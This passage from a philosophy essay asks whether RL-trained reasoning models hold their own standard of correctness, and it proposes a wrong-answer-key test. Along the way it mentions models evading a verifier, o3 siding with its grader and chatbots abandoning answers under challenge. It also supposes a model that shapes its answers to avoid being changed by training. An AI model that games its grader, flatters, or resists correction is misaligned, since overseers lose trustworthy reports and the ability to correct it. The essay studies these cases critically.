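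They also argue that training a reasoning model to "think aloud" makes its text "purpose-structured". The text has the form of purposeful work because people wrote the material it came from, but the model does not care whether the work succeeds. This describes a distilled model well, but it leaves out that RLVR also strengthens some of the inherited patterns and discards others according to their results.

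### Could selection in training be a stake?

If training strengthens habits that work and removes those that don't, a habit of checking does face something like a struggle to survive. Kou and colleagues got a small model to write "wait", and training with GRPO removed the habit. A check that regularly corrected wrong answers would probably have lasted. None of the enactive papers discusses whether a habit could struggle to survive in this way, but two of their ideas are relevant.

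Barandiaran and Almendros think that norms can come from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from metabolism. For example, someone who writes every morning strengthens the habit by writing, and the habit becomes part of who they are. Similarly, in RLVR, using a successful check makes the model more likely to use it again.

But exercising the check does not strengthen it, because the network changes only after a separate program has scored the trace and updated the parameters. The same paper also describes a hospital patient in the care of a nurse, whose actions serve the patient's norms but are not the patient's own. The training program likewise changes the model's behaviour from outside. However, the patient's body would deteriorate without care, and it is hard to say what would deteriorate in the model. A wrong answer leads to an update that makes similar answers less likely,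 which corrects the model but does not injure it.

It is also unclear which individual would have something at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros raise this problem for language models in general, since the system could be the text being processed, the network or the hardware. A single trace ends whether it succeeds or fails, and the network continues in altered form either way. A habit of checking can disappear, but that does not give it a stake in continuing, because it does nothing to preserve itself.

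Selection also stops when training ends. A company may later withdraw a model that makes too many mistakes, but that is again the company's decision, not the model's. One could instead count the company, its training programs and its models as one system. This larger system does work to keep itself going, and it could lose customers over wrong answers. The stake would then belong to the company, which is roughly what Birhane and McGann already say.

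Birhane and McGann use "algospeak" as an example of having a stake. People on social media write "unalive" instead of "dead" because they badly want to keep talking and automatic filters suppress posts about death. Birhane and McGann doubt that a language model would change its words this way without being told to. But Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that rejected English answers, and those models also learned to get around it.

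The behaviour looks alike but has a different explanation. People invent such words because they want to discuss a subject and would be frustrated if they could not. The models produced many random variations, and training kept those that passed. Getting around a filter is therefore poor evidence of a stake unless something shows that the system was trying to continue.

A model that reasoned about its training and chose its answers to avoid being changed would be a harder case for the enactive view, because what it needed to stay as it was would partly regulate its activity. The versions of o3 that followed a grader's preferences are not examples of this, since pleasing a grader is different from protecting oneself from change.

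### Working properly and still being wrong

Even a real stake might not supply the right standard. A mathematician who publishes a flawed proof that everyone accepts may have a long and happy career. If norms come only from what sustains a person or an identity, it is hard to explain what is wrong in this case.

An enactivist can reply that the mathematician cares about whether proofs are sound. Barandiaran and Almendros describe themselves as struggling to write their lines correctly because they want to do good work as philosophers, and preserving that identity gives the task its norms. On this view, a hidden flaw in a proof would be a failure by the mathematician's own standard. But the flaw is a failure because the proof is unsound, not because it threatens the mathematician's identity, which remains intact. The reply seems to rely on a standard of soundness that self-maintenance has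 not explained.

John Haugeland argued for a similar conclusion in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). According to Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, Haugeland set out to show that neither biological nor social rules can be a foundation for telling the truth. A mechanism can meet a biological norm, by working as selection shaped it, and still produce a false result. Someone can also meet a social norm by doing what the community does, even when the whole community is mistaken.

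Dretske's account faces the same difficulty when the verifier is wrong, as when it accepts 12,499 as the number of whole numbers from 2,500 to 14,999 (the right answer is 12,500). A check that learned from this verifier to pass answers that are one too low would be doing what training had selected it to do, so by the standard of its learned function it would not be malfunctioning. One could say instead that its function was to indicate correct answers and that it learned this badly, but the history of rewards does not support that description over the first.

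Haugeland's own account starts from two kinds of skill, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates with chess. Mundane skills include recognising the pieces and telling a diagonal from a straight line. A constitutive skill is the "resilient" ability to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules that make it chess.

Suppose a player finds a bishop on a dark square, although it started on a light one and bishops move only diagonally. Someone with only mundane skills could report the bishop's position and carry on. A player with constitutive skills knows that this cannot happen in a legal game, and tries to work out whether someone made an illegal move, someone knocked the piece, or the player misremembered where it started.

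In arithmetic, a model might get 408 for 17 × 24 by one method and 398 by another. If it takes the most common result of several attempts, it treats the conflict as noise. It is closer to the chess player if it recognises that the two results cannot both be right and looks for the faulty step. It could also use a separate test based on remainders after division by 9, which are easy to find because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. The remainders of 17 and 24 are 8 and 6, and their product, 48, leaves 3. The correct answer must also leave 3, as 408 does, but 398 leaves 2.

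Resilience matters because a standard gives little guidance if a system abandons it under any pressure. In the FlipFlop experiment, chatbots often changed their answers when challenged without a reason. A system that holds a standard should change its answer when it meets a better argument, and otherwise keep it.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. A norm has authority over them when they can endorse it after such reflection. On this view, for the standard of correctness to be the model's own, the model would have to be able to ask whether the test behind its impulse to write "this works" was a good one, even if the impulse were always right.

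Zönnchen and colleagues take a related distinction from Luhmann. The immune system separates the body's own cells from invaders but does not observe itself doing so, whereas science can apply its distinction between true and false to its own methods. A model is more like the immune system when it compares its answer with a target, and more like science when it checks whether hitting the target would answer the question.

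### A test with a wrong answer key

This kind of questioning should show up in behaviour. Suppose researchers give a model the counting problem, its own answer of 12,500 and an answer key that says 12,499. A model that defers to the key might adopt 12,499 and invent a justification, while one that always keeps its answers would stay with 12,500. A model that holds the standard should find the reason for the difference. It could try the method on a short range and conclude that the key left out the final + 1.

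The test requires a model to accept correct answer keys as well as reject wrong ones. Suppose the model is right and the key is wrong on 100 problems, and the reverse is true on another 100. A model that always defers to the key would settle on the right answer for 100 of the 200 problems, and so would a model that never defers. A model that rejects 80 of the wrong keys and accepts 85 of the right ones would settle on the right answer for 165, which neither always deferring nor never deferring could explain.

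Researchers can also check whether the model's stated reason affects its verdict. If they change the question so that it excludes 14,999, the key's answer of 12,499 becomes correct. A model that has only learned that answer keys tend to be one short would still reject it.

The researchers could also tell the model that a program will grade its answer by the faulty key. A model might then explain why the key is wrong but still answer 12,499, following a standard other than correctness. Later versions of o3 similarly tended to side with their grader, but that experiment concerned preferences, not mathematical errors.

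Developers could train a model to pass by putting wrong answer keys into the training data and rewarding the model for spotting them. But an external verifier would then have selected the habit of questioning the key too, so the same question would arise about whether the standard behind that habit was the model's own.

The best answer is that people also learn criticism from teachers, and it becomes their own when they can apply it to cases they were not taught. A model trained on answer keys with arithmetic slips might be tested on a correct key to a badly worded question, or on a scoring rule that rewards listing examples instead of stating a general rule. The strongest evidence would be the model giving good reasons against the rule that had rewarded its criticism. No set of tests could completely rule out imitation, but each new kind of fault the model identified would make memorisation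 a less plausible explanation.

The test would probably not satisfy Korsgaard, for whom endorsement belongs to a self-conscious agent who has to decide what to do. A model can write "I stand by 12,500" without endorsing anything. The test measures whether the model responds to reasons, which is a weaker condition than endorsement. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, defends a status between simple goal pursuit and Korsgaard's kind of reflection. He argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons.

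Reasoning traces sometimes show something like looking ahead. A model that substitutes a possible solution into an equation and drops it because it doesn't fit has worked out what follows from an answer before committing to it. But looking ahead helps a system reach a goal it already has, and doesn't require it to assess whether that goal, or the test for it, is the right one.

### How the accounts apply to three kinds of model

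The accounts differ most clearly over models that check their work in similar ways but learned it differently. The table compares a zero-RL model such as R1-Zero, a distilled model fine-tuned only on another model's traces, and a model that Chen and colleagues rewarded only for predicting the verifier's verdict on its own solutions. The philosophers did not discuss these cases, so the entries are inferences from their accounts.

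| What makes the standard the model's own | Zero-RL model | Distilled model | Model trained to predict verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned function (Dretske) | Yes, for checks that raised the success rate | Yes, but the function may be to write what the other model would write | Yes, but the function may be to match the verifier |
| A learned goal (Butlin) | Yes, if each token counts as an output | No | Yes, on the same condition |
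| Self-maintenance (enactivism) | No | No | No |
| Answerability (Haugeland) | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |
| Reflective endorsement (Korsgaard) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

On Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, how a model was trained affects whether its standard of correctness is its own, even if its behaviour does not reveal the training. A model distilled from R1 could write the same check as R1 and correct the same mistake. But its training would have rewarded it for copying R1's wrong checks as much as the right ones, so its original standard was resemblance to R1. Butlin accepts that history can matter in this way, even for a perfect replica of a person that came into existence by chance. Readers who find this implausible have a reason to prefer an account based on what the model can do now.

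The model trained to predict verdicts is closer to the zero-RL model than it seems, though it looks like the plainest case of imitation. Both were rewarded for agreeing with an answer key, the zero-RL model through its answers and the other through its judgements. In zero-RL, the verifier never scores a check directly, so a check is reinforced only if it tends to improve the answer. In verdict training, the judgement itself has to agree with the key, but the working that leads up to it, such as redoing a sum, is still only a means. That working could acquire the function of finding errors in the same way as a zero-RL model's checks. This may be why Chen and colleagues' models became better at recovering from planted mistakes even when nobody asked them for a verdict.

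Most models in use do not fit into a single column. R1 learned from example traces as well as from reinforcement learning, and even R1-Zero inherited some habits from its base model. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as reinforcement learning explains more of what it does. On that view, a single model could still perform some checks mainly because its examples contained them, and others because they led to right answers. The erased "wait" shows that reinforcement learning can remove a copied habit that does not help the model reach right answers. If a copied check survived because it caught errors, its function would have changed, though its wording might not have.

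The enactive row is the same throughout because none of the training methods gives a model a process of its own to maintain. An enactivist can agree that one model tests its answer against the question while another predicts the verifier's verdict, and still deny that either has a norm of its own. That difference matters most on Haugeland's account, which does not favour any of the three models in advance. A distilled model that rejected wrong answer keys for good reasons would meet Haugeland's standard better than a zero-RL model that deferred to them.
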